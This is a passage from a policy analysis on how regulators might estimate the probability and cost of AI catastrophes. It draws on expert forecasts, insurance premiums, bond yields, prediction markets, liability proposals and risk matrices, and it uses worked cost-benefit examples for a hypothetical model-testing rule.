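On the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public regularly answer new questions over three years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a forecast of the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. In April and May, the median expert expected this length to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached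 3.1 hours.

Shortly afterwards, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause more than a tenth of humanity to die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for slow and rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds their forecast without conditions, and the median of four leading AI models asked a similar question in September:

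| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, no condition | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Underestimating AI progress can lead to underestimating the risk. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and equally likely, the experts' figures would imply a risk of 0.54 percent by 2030, nearly twice their estimate.

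A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, close to the largest disaster in the example. A 0.3 percent risk spread evenly over the four and a half years to the end of 2030 is about 1 in 1,500 a year. At $13 million a death, the expected loss is around $7 trillion a year, and the example rule would break even if it reduced that loss by one part in 14,000. With a loss that large, almost any rule that reduces the risk would pass a cost-benefit test. An agency that accepts the forecast would learn more from studying what outside testers catch than from refining the 0.3 percent estimate.

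Forecasts of smaller harms are more useful for ordinary rulemaking. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The two groups nearly agree here, though they were far apart on extinction in 2022. The public said 35 percent. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and experts expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The FBI will publish the actual figure, so an agency can learn within a few years how far to trust these forecasters.

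### What one panel thought of legal measures

Researchers can ask experts about rules as well as risks. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study that RAND ran in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, 24 American experts on AI technology and policy considered 11 kinds of legal and policy measure for reducing the chance of a catastrophe.

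The experts were not enthusiastic about most of the measures, and by the end they were more skeptical that most were feasible. They thought best of incentives to find and disclose risks, and of voluntary safety standards. They thought mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what were the least promising.

That result seems to count against the example rule, which is a mandatory standard with compulsory outside tests. But the panel judged both desirability and feasibility, so a rule can score badly because Congress will not pass it, even if it would work well. A cost-benefit analysis estimates what a rule would do once in force. An agency also cannot calculate benefits by multiplying a rating of "uncertain desirability" by $13 trillion. For an impact assessment, the same 24 people would have had to estimate how much each measure would lower the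 probability of a defined harm. Romanosky and colleagues do provide evidence on the baseline. Their experts thought broad federal action unlikely for five to ten years, which supports comparing a rule with voluntary measures and state laws instead of with nothing.

### Who answers, and how the question looks

People who think AI catastrophe is likely are more inclined to spend a career studying it, so a panel of specialists in AI risk is partly selected for its conclusion. AI specialists in general may have the opposite bias, since many earn their living building it. Published work is also a poor guide to expertise. *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, noticed nobody with substantial knowledge of machine learning among the tournament's experts he dealt with, though he saw only a small part of the tournament.

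Forty-six experts are also worth fewer than 46 independent opinions if they have read the same papers. When the errors of n experts have an average correlation of r with each other, averaging their answers removes only as much random error as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r at 0.3, 46 experts count as about three, and a thousand would hardly count for more. Asking AI models does not escape this, because developers train them on much the same text, including earlier forecasts. The four models behind the September figures still ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent for 2050, so they had not simply copied one answer.

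The tournament's organizers showed participants seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5 percent. Some participants probably anchored on that number. The way a question is asked can have an even larger effect. When the organizers surveyed members of the public, those who answered in the form "1 in X," after seeing examples of rare events, gave a median chance of extinction from AI roughly a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Either the format or the examples could have caused the difference. People who think in whole percentages can't choose a number between 0 and 1 percent, and people who have just read about lightning strikes may think a one-in-a-million risk is normal.

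Specialists probably do better, but an agency should not assume that the answer format has no effect on them. It could ask half the panel for percentages and half for odds, and would have to report any large gap between the two groups as part of the uncertainty. For the million-death disaster in the example, the break-even threshold is 1 in 26,000, or about 0.004 percent, and hardly anyone will write down a number that small unprompted.

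Researchers can't pay forecasters according to whether humanity is extinct in 2100, so they sometimes reward forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but also to stay near the expected consensus. Such questions can also confuse readers, because a forecast that a quarter of experts will choose some answer is different from a 25 percent chance that the answer is true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the current panel, misdescribed a question of this type, and the institute corrected it after commenters pointed out the error.

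Asking for percentages and selecting worried specialists push estimates up, while experts' slowness to recognize AI progress pushes them down. An agency that reports the median when answers vary widely will usually understate the expected loss, because the few high answers contribute most of it.

### What a good record can show

Collective forecasts are fairly reliable on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarizes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, some of them prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI models now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional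 questions. Nearly all of a regulator's questions are instead about what would happen if some condition held, and according to Alexander, researchers still need to learn how far the models' success extends to other types of question, including these.

A forecasting record like this is hard to extend to catastrophes, partly because of arithmetic. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If there is no catastrophe next year, a forecaster who said 0.3 percent scores 0.000009 and one who said 3 percent scores 0.0009. Both scores look excellent, although the forecasts imply expected losses that differ by a factor of ten. Adding more questions doesn't help much either. If a forecaster gives 1,000 unrelated events a 1-in-1,000 chance each and is right, there is a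 37 percent chance that none of them happens. If the true chance of each is 1 in 10,000, there is a 90 percent chance that none happens, so seeing none happen is only weak evidence that the forecaster's estimates were too high.

The tournament offers a more direct test. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 settled questions and beliefs about long-run risks, so short-term accuracy gave regulators little reason to side with either the optimists or the pessimists about extinction. Weighting the participants by their record, as Cooke's model does, would have left their disagreement about extinction roughly unchanged.

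Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change formula did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. A forecaster who always predicts "no disaster" will have a nearly perfect record until a disaster happens.

Good calibration on ordinary questions shows that a person can tell a 60 percent chance from a 90 percent one, starts from how often things usually happen, and changes an estimate when the evidence changes. Those skills apply to the separate steps between a rule and a harm, where forecasts can be checked. For the example rule, an agency could ask its panel what share of deliberately planted dangers outside testers will find, how many novices will complete a laboratory task with next year's models, and how often thieves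 will get past a developer's new security. Within a year or two, it would know whose forecasts were accurate. It could then give those people's estimates more weight on the same steps for the next generation of models, and leave the probability of the disaster itself as a range.

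## Market prices as evidence of AI risk

When experts' estimates of a risk differ by a factor of 200, an agency may prefer to look at market prices. Regulators already use wages to value preventing a death, and they could use other prices to estimate a probability. Insurers, bondholders and bettors lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have a reason to judge it carefully. To use their prices, an agency has to separate the probability from everything else that affects the price.

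### What a premium contains

An insurance premium has to cover expected payouts, the insurer's expenses, and the cost of holding capital in case the payouts are much larger than expected:

premium = (probability of a payout × average payout) + expenses + charge for capital

Suppose a developer pays $3 million a year for an insurance policy that pays $100 million if one of its models causes a serious accident. If the insurer's expenses are $400,000 and its charge for capital is $1.6 million, $1 million is left for expected payouts, which implies a yearly probability of 1 in 100. Outsiders can often find out the premium, but they have to guess how much of it goes to each of these parts. If the charge for capital were only $600,000, the implied probability would be 1 in 50.

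The method gets worse as accidents get rarer. If an insurer's expenses and capital costs total $2 million, insuring against a 1-in-1,000 accident costs $2.1 million, and insuring against a 1-in-10,000 accident costs $2.01 million. A tenfold difference in probability changes the premium by about 4 percent, and quotes from two insurers could easily differ by more than that.

Catastrophe bonds pass extreme risks from insurers to investors. Investors deposit money and earn a higher yield than on a safe bond, but if a specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps the deposit. Suppose investors would lose their whole deposit in the disaster and demand an extra 6 percent a year. They probably put the yearly probability of the disaster below 6 percent, since part of the extra yield compensates them for taking the risk. Carpenter notes in AI Frontiers that some writers want to use these bonds for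 AI. Because investors pay in advance, the insurer gets the money even if the disaster bankrupts them. But the whole market is worth tens of billions of dollars, so it could not cover even the $130 billion disaster in the example.

### Insurers and AI in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most business insurance covered AI by default because the policies did not mention it. For example, the law firm Fenwick notes that a cyber policy could pay for a data breach involving AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Its definition of generative AI, reprinted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any model trained on data that can create content or responses, which includes every chatbot. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest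 in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an exclusion that removes general liability coverage for bodily injury and property damage caused by generative AI, which are among the main harms a safety rule is meant to prevent.

Some insurers want broader AI exclusions. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) describes an "absolute" AI exclusion from Berkley, but says cyber or property policies may still cover some losses, such as a supply-chain disruption. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Berkley's proposed wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers made similar requests, and that state regulators approved more than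 80 percent of them.

Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI risks do not necessarily do so. In July, a lawyer told Carrier Management (2026) that she expected insurers to adopt exclusions rapidly, but that nobody yet knew how broad they would be. Start-ups and some established insurers now sell dedicated AI policies. In a November interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that most companies had not bought one. Her company plans to sell underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in this gap in coverage. If she is right, an agency would have few prices to study.

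An insurer may exclude a risk without expecting a disaster. It may lack the claims history to set a price, or it may fear that many customers will claim at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will almost never have more than 20, so $200 million is nearly always enough to pay them. If all the companies use the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, the insurer has a 99 percent chance of no claims and a 1 percent chance of owing $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money in reserve in the second, so it might charge far more or refuse to sell the policy.

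Developers face the same shortage of insurance. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned of losses that could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Insurance can also fall short for ordinary losses. Anthropic's did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

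### Nuclear power's capped cover

The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power since 1957 through the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much the industry can owe the public after an accident. As the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance* explains, plant owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If the damage exceeds that amount, the owners of all the reactors contribute to a second layer, which brings total coverage to about $16 billion. In 2024, Congress extended the act for 40 years, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

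The second layer would pay out slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports that owners would contribute at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, or about $2.3 billion for all 95 reactors, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years. Congress would have to approve any payment above the limit, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. So far, no accident has cost more than the private insurance covers.

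The private premium for a nuclear plant therefore reflects only the first $500 million of damage. The insurer would pay the same for an accident that did $1 billion of damage as for one that did $1 trillion. A cap on AI cover would have a similar effect. With the heavy-tailed losses used earlier, where the smallest loss is $130 million, insurers whose cover stopped at $16 billion would expect to pay about $755 million a year. Premiums would then leave out about two-thirds of the expected loss, which was $2.39 billion when the calculation included disasters of up to a billion deaths.

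Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes a federal backstop, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, for AI losses that hit many companies at once. The backstop could bring insurers back to covering smaller losses, and regulators would learn something about those risks from the premiums. But if the government charged for the backstop, it would have to set the price itself, and it lacks the probabilities needed to do so.

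### Harm larger than the developer

Even without a legal cap, a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets might cause the million-death disaster in the example, a loss of $13 trillion. Its assets would cover less than 0.8 percent of the loss, and it has no financial reason to insure the rest.

If the disaster has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, society's expected loss is $13 billion a year and the developer's is $100 million. Halving the risk would be worth $6.5 billion a year to society but $50 million to the developer. If halving the risk cost $500 million a year, as the example rule does, the developer would refuse to pay, even though society would gain 13 times the cost.

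The gap can also mislead an analyst. With no expenses or charge for capital, the developer's premium would be $100 million. An analyst who divided that by the full $13 trillion would put the probability at 1 in 130,000, when it is 1 in 1,000.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to use liability law to close this gap. In an essay for Noema, he points out that a developer whose AI killed a million people would go bankrupt, and that beyond bankruptcy a company has no financial reason to care how much more harm it does. His solution, set out by Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is to collect the money earlier. When a model causes a smaller accident that the developer can afford, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct could have caused. In simplified form,

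punitive damages = expected harm nobody could pay for / probability of a smaller accident that reaches court

If releasing a model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of the $13 trillion disaster and a 1-in-5 chance of a smaller accident, the damages for the smaller accident would be about $65 billion. The developer would then expect to pay $13 billion, equal to the expected harm from the disaster. If the chance of a smaller accident were only 1 in 10, the damages would have to be $130 billion, more than the developer owns.

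The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes two further parts of Weil's framework. Developers would be liable even if they had been careful, and they would have to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous. The insurance could raise the limit on what they can pay, but only if insurers were willing to sell it.

One objection is that developers might concentrate on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and do little about catastrophes. Weil concedes the point in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants the damages for an accident to depend heavily on how closely its risk is linked to the risk of catastrophe. They should be high if the measures that prevent that kind of accident also make a catastrophe less likely, and low if they don't.

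Other legal scholars think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the core problem directly, because it makes developers pay for risks they impose on others. American courts might not allow damages on this scale, since the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional.

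The proposal is also partly circular for an agency that wants to infer the probability of catastrophe from insurance premiums. A court would have to estimate that probability before it could set damages, and insurers would base their premiums on what they expected courts to decide. The premiums would therefore give the agency a judge's or jury's estimate rather than an independent one.

### Growth, extinction and interest rates

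Interest rates can in theory reflect a catastrophe that nobody could insure, because they depend on how much people want to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savings available, borrowers have to offer higher interest. The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule:

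r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation, and g is the growth rate of consumption. A higher σ means people are more willing to move consumption from one year to another. The term ρ measures impatience and rises with the risk of death. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1 percent, growth of 1 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent, which Chow and colleagues use to define the good outcome of transformative AI, gives a rate of 31 percent.

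Faster growth and extinction risk both push the interest rate up, so an agency cannot tell from the rate alone which one investors expect. With the same σ and the same basic impatience, a 3 percent rate could mean 2 percent growth and no extinction risk, or 1 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction.

Chow and colleagues tested the growth half of the argument using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts for 89 countries, and found that real interest rates tend to be higher where expected growth is higher. There is no comparable record for testing the extinction half. In an earlier post, they had noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong, and a low rate could still mean either.

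The theory also has exceptions. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate. With growth that varies around its average in a standard way (a lognormal distribution), the formula becomes

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

where Var is the variance of growth. Growth may also fail to raise rates if AI keeps creating new things that people want to buy, because an extra dollar would then stay valuable however rich they became.

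Even if the theory is right, most risks that matter to a regulator are too small to detect in interest rates. The example rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of the million-death disaster by 1 in 26,000. A change of that size in the risk of extinction, a far worse outcome, would move interest rates by about 0.004 percentage points. Long-term bond yields often move ten times as much in a day.

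### Bond yields around model releases

Studying how yields change when AI news arrives avoids some of the problems of interpreting their level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should have risen if investors took each release as a sign of faster growth or greater danger. Instead, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

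To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates drawn from within each year. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release, random dates produced changes in ten-year yields as large as the real one less than 1 percent of the time. A separate test, which shifted the whole series of yields forward and backward in time, gave 4 percent. With 30 days on either side, the figures were 4 percent for random dates and 19 percent for shifted yields. After a correction for testing many maturities at once, only the results for the shorter window held up, at 4 percent for random dates and 8 percent for shifted yields.

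Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner, and hardly changed around the other 13. This is fairly good evidence that investors respond to AI news, although it comes from only three years, in which much else was happening.

The meaning of the response is much less clear. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, each release either lowered the growth investors expected by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly probability they gave to an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome could be extinction, or so much wealth that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the second reading adds up to a drop of 2.9 points, so investors would have needed to start with a yearly probability of at least 2.9 percent, which seems much too high.

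They also compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked bonds that mature on the same day. Both would be worthless if humanity died out before then, so a change in the chance of extinction would move their prices by the same proportion. But the ratio between the prices did change for longer maturities, so extinction cannot be the whole explanation.

Other economists have suggested ways that yields could fall even as growth speeds up. AI might make rich people richer, and they save more of what they get. It might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, although the price of insurance against a US default showed little sign of this. Or it might benefit shareholders while the people who buy bonds lose income. Caleb Maresca modeled this last possibility. In the model, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from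 2 to 11 percent and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. But in Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a race to build up wealth before AI arrives can push rates up.

Yields also seem to depend on the kind of model released. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), finds that they fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. The difference could reflect expectations about safety, or about competition and profits. None of these results gives an agency a probability of disaster to use in an impact assessment.

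### Prediction markets

Prediction market prices are easier to interpret. A typical contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract costs 10 cents, traders who think the probability is above 10 percent expect to profit by buying it, and those who think it is lower expect to profit by selling. The price settles at a rough average of their estimates, weighted by how much they bet.

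Prices near zero are less reliable. Suppose a contract on an AI disaster in the next year costs 3 cents, and a trader is sure the disaster will not happen. The trader can bet against it by paying 97 cents now to receive $1 in a year, a return of about 3 percent. If a savings account pays 4 percent and the exchange pays no interest, the bet is not worth making. The price could therefore stay at 3 cents even if the disaster were impossible. That price corresponds to a 3 percent probability, far above the example rule's threshold of 0.004 percent for the million-death disaster.

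An agency needs to know how a rule would change the probability. The economist Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, shows how traders could estimate such effects, using the example of whether moving troops would lead to war. For the example rule, the exchange could sell contracts on whether the government adopts it and whether a $1 billion AI accident follows. These prices are invented:

| The contract pays $1 if | Price |
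|---|---|
| The government adopts the rule | 38 cents |
| It adopts the rule and an accident happens | 4.02 cents |
| It does not adopt the rule | 62 cents |
| It does not adopt the rule and an accident happens | 3.44 cents |

Dividing the second price by the first gives a 10.6 percent probability of an accident with the rule. Dividing the last by the third gives 5.5 percent without it, so the rule appears to nearly double the risk.

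But the same prices are consistent with a rule that works well. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that next year's models will be alarming. If they are, the government is 80 percent likely to adopt the rule, and the chance of an accident is 20 percent without it and 15 percent with it. If the models are reassuring, the government is only 20 percent likely to adopt the rule, and the chance of an accident is 4 percent without it and 3 percent with it. The rule cuts the risk by a quarter in both cases, so always adopting it would lower the overall probability of an accident to 6.6 percent, compared with 8.8 percent if it were never adopted. Traders who knew this would still arrive at the prices in the table, because adoption would suggest that the models were alarming.

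In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compares this problem to the link between vitamin D and long life. People with plenty of vitamin D live longer, but they also tend to be richer and thinner, so vitamin D pills may do little. ("Futarchy" is Hanson's name for a government that uses such markets to choose policies.) Hanson discusses the problem in *Decision Selection Bias*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, but thinks it can be fixed. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, on the same blog, he notes that conditional prices are sound if the decision is random.

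Deciding by lottery works in principle, but a court would probably strike down a safety rule that an agency adopted that way. If the agency used a lottery only 5 percent of the time, the exchange would have to cancel the relevant bets the other 95 percent, and traders would have little reason to study the question. More realistically, the agency could run a smaller experiment in which it randomly chooses some models for extra testing and lets traders bet on whether users find a serious flaw in each model within six months.

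Hanson also lists thin markets and incentives to distort prices as problems. In a market with few traders, a developer that wanted to avoid a $100 million compliance bill might spend $1 million on bets that made the rule look useless. In a large market, other traders would profit by correcting the price, but few people may want to trade contracts on the details of an AI rule.

### Bets that nobody can collect

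The prices of insurance policies, bonds and prediction contracts cannot measure the risk that civilization ends, because nobody could collect the payout. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worth nothing to its buyer, whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in two. Share prices have a similar limit. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing describe risks, including a threat to humanity. But a shareholder can lose only the price of the shares, so a share price could not fall further for extinction than for an ordinary bankruptcy.

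Interest rates are a partial exception, because people who expect extinction might spend their savings beforehand. But a trader who thinks bond prices don't reflect the danger profits only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money.

Disasters that leave survivors also distort prices. If an attack that killed a million people might close the exchange or bankrupt the insurer, buyers will pay less for protection. A contract that pays $1 if a disaster happens might sell for 1 cent, even if the disaster has a 2 percent chance, because buyers think they would have only an even chance of being paid afterward. But a payout is worth more when everyone has become poorer, so people may pay more for protection than they expect to get back, which makes the probability look too high. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

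Expected bailouts lower prices further. If developers and insurers think the government will pay 80 percent of a $130 billion loss, their prices will reflect only the remaining $26 billion.

Rules for future models also need longer forecasts than most markets provide. Insurers usually sell one-year liability policies, so a premium in 2027 is weak evidence of the risk from models in 2029. A prediction contract can run longer, but at 4 percent interest, a certain payment of $1 in 24 years is worth 39 cents today.

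### Harms that prices can measure

Prices are most useful for losses that happen often, affect many customers separately and are small compared with insurers' capital. These probably include losses from AI-assisted fraud, data leaks and faulty chatbot advice. Even the smallest disaster in the example is near the limit, since its $130 billion loss is about what insurers worldwide paid for all natural catastrophes in 2024.

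An agency could use premiums for these smaller harms to measure part of the example rule's benefit. Suppose 2,000 companies each pay $300,000 a year for an AI policy, and insurers expect to pay out 60 percent of premiums in claims. Expected losses are then $360 million a year. If insurers found that outside testing of the models reduced claims by 15 percent, the rule would save $54 million a year, not counting uninsured losses. The agency would have to check that the testing caused the reduction, because careful companies may be more likely to choose tested models.

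Saving $54 million would lower the break-even threshold for the million-death disaster only slightly, from 1 in 26,000 to about 1 in 29,000.

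## Qualitative assessment and scenarios

An agency can measure fraud and data leaks from insurance claims, but for a disaster it may have no figure that it would defend in public. It can then describe the disaster instead. A qualitative assessment is a reasoned description or ranking of effects that have no number. American rules allow it, and Clinton's Executive Order 12866 tells agencies to include effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider." Officials use four main forms:

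- In a plain description, they explain in words who could suffer, how, and how badly.
- In a ranking, they sort harms by likelihood and severity, usually on a grid called a risk matrix.
- In multi-criteria scoring, they give each policy option points on several criteria, weight the points and add them up.
- In a structured scenario, they write out one possible disaster step by step so that specialists can examine it.

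Plain description is the easiest of these to do badly. The sentence "testing may reduce the risk of severe harm" is equally true of a rule that costs $5 million and one that costs $5 billion. A better description of the example rule would trace the steps from the test to the harm: which dangerous abilities the testers look for, how often they have found them so far, what a developer would have to do next, and whether anyone could undo the damage if a test failed. Critics could then dispute a particular step, although nobody could subtract the rule's cost from a benefit described only in words.

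### Risk matrices

A risk matrix usually has five bands for likelihood and five for severity, which makes 25 cells. Britain's National Risk Register presents its risks on a grid of this kind. The bands below are invented:

| Band | Yearly likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 2% | Under 10 |
| 2 | 2–10% | 10–99 |
| 3 | 10–30% | 100–999 |
| 4 | 30–60% | 1,000–9,999 |
| 5 | Over 60% | 10,000 or more |

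Suppose one analyst puts the yearly probability of the example's million-death disaster at 1 in 100, and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. Both probabilities are under 2 percent, so both analysts mark the same cell, with likelihood 1 and severity 5. But the expected loss is $130 billion a year at the higher probability and $130 million at the lower. If the example rule removed a tenth of the risk, it would save $13 billion or $13 million a year, at a cost of $500 million. The rule would be worth having under the first estimate but not the second, and the matrix doesn't show this difference.

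Severity has the same problem, because the top band has no upper limit. A disaster that kills 10,000 people gets the same rating as one that kills a billion.

Many users multiply the two band numbers to get a single score. The million-death disaster then scores 1 × 5 = 5. An accident that would kill 200 people and has a 35 percent chance of happening each year scores 4 × 3 = 12, so it ranks higher. But the accident's expected loss is $910 million a year, less than a hundredth of the disaster's if the disaster has a 1-in-100 chance of happening. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that matrices can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, and that they can do worse than chance when rarer harms tend to be more severe, as is probably the case with AI risks.

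A matrix can also fail to show an improvement. If a rule halved the probability of the million-death disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, its expected benefit would be $6.5 billion a year, but the disaster would stay in the same cell.

Wider bands solve part of the problem. If each band starts at ten times the value of the one below, analysts can add the band numbers instead of multiplying them, because the logarithm of probability × loss is the sum of the two logarithms. But five tenfold bands cover only a factor of 100,000, and the three disasters in the example take up that whole range, leaving no room for ordinary accidents. The likelihood band is also hard to choose. In the survey on man-made epidemics, the middle half of the forecasts spanned a factor of 200, so they would fall in at least three different bands.

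### Multi-criteria scoring

With multi-criteria scoring, an agency can compare options on things that have no common unit. If an option gets s₁, s₂, … points on criteria with weights w₁, w₂, …, then

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Suppose an agency compares the example rule with a cheaper one that only makes developers publish their own test results. These scores out of 10 are invented:

| Criterion | Publication only | Example rule |
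|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of disaster | 2 | 7 |
| Low cost | 9 | 4 |
| Fast access to new products | 9 | 6 |

With a weight of 40 percent on safety and 30 percent on each of the other two criteria, publication scores 6.2 and the example rule 5.8. With weights of 50, 25 and 25 percent, the example rule scores 6.0 and publication 5.5. The decision therefore depends on the weight given to safety, and few officials could explain why it should be 50 percent rather than 40.

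The weights also imply a price for safety, although the table contains no dollar amounts. If publication cost $50 million a year, the five-point difference in cost would represent $450 million, or $90 million a point. With safety weighted at 50 and cost at 25, a point of safety counts as much as two points of cost, or $180 million. The agency would therefore be valuing the example rule's five-point advantage in safety at $900 million a year, perhaps without realizing it. It should have asked how bad the disaster would be before choosing the weights, because five points of safety are worth far more if the worst case is a billion deaths than if it is 10,000. The table also counts delay twice, since delay accounts for half of the example rule's cost and also lowers its score on access to products.

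### The Commission's assessment of the AI Act

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission compared five options: a voluntary label for AI products, separate rules for particular sectors, a single law for high-risk uses, the same law with voluntary codes of conduct for other uses, and a single law for all AI regardless of risk. It judged them on effectiveness, efficiency, coherence with other policies and proportionality, and chose the law for high-risk uses with the codes of conduct.

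The officials estimated compliance costs in euros but put no money value on the injuries and discrimination that the law would prevent, so they judged efficiency by comparing a monetary figure with a description. European practice has long allowed this. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, notes that the Commission's general guidelines from 2009, since replaced, required a full cost-benefit analysis only if analysts could express the most significant part of both costs and benefits in money.

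Describing effects in words worked reasonably well for the uses the officials had in mind, such as software that screens job applicants, because they could say who might suffer and what a safeguard would do about it. But the proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose, and a model that can write poems, software and laboratory instructions has no single purpose. The assessment hardly covered general-purpose models, and none of its options dealt with them separately, so lawmakers had no official comparison to start from when they added duties for these models. The final act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the 2021 assessment had not examined what such a threshold would cost or prevent.

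Later European assessments and Britain's in 2023 did little better on severe harm. In 2022, the Commission estimated that its proposed directive on AI liability, which it withdrew in 2025, would raise the value of the AI market by roughly €500 million to €1.1 billion. This benefit was extra business, not avoided harm. In November 2025, when the Commission proposed to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act, it published a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment.

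### How often benefits go without a number

American guidance treats full quantification as the norm, but agencies rarely achieve it. Sinden examined 45 analyses of major EPA rules that the White House finished reviewing between October 2002 and September 2015. EPA has a reputation for doing this work better than other agencies, yet all 45 analyses left several kinds of benefit without a money value. In 36 of them (80 percent), EPA called these benefits important, significant or substantial, although in nine it hedged with words such as "potentially."

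When EPA did not put a dollar value on a benefit, it blamed missing data and methods. It never argued that a benefit was impossible to value in money. More than two-thirds of the analyses mentioned a lack of time, money or other resources.

EPA often could not put a money value on the benefits a rule was meant to produce. Fifteen of the rules aimed to reduce toxic air pollutants such as benzene and arsenic, and for 13 of these, EPA put no money value on that reduction. In eight of the 13, all the measured benefit came from fine particles that the same equipment also removed. An agency could similarly count the $54 million a year that testing under the example rule might save on insured losses such as fraud and data leaks, and describe the disasters only in text. The example rule would then look like a consumer protection measure that costs nine times what it saves.

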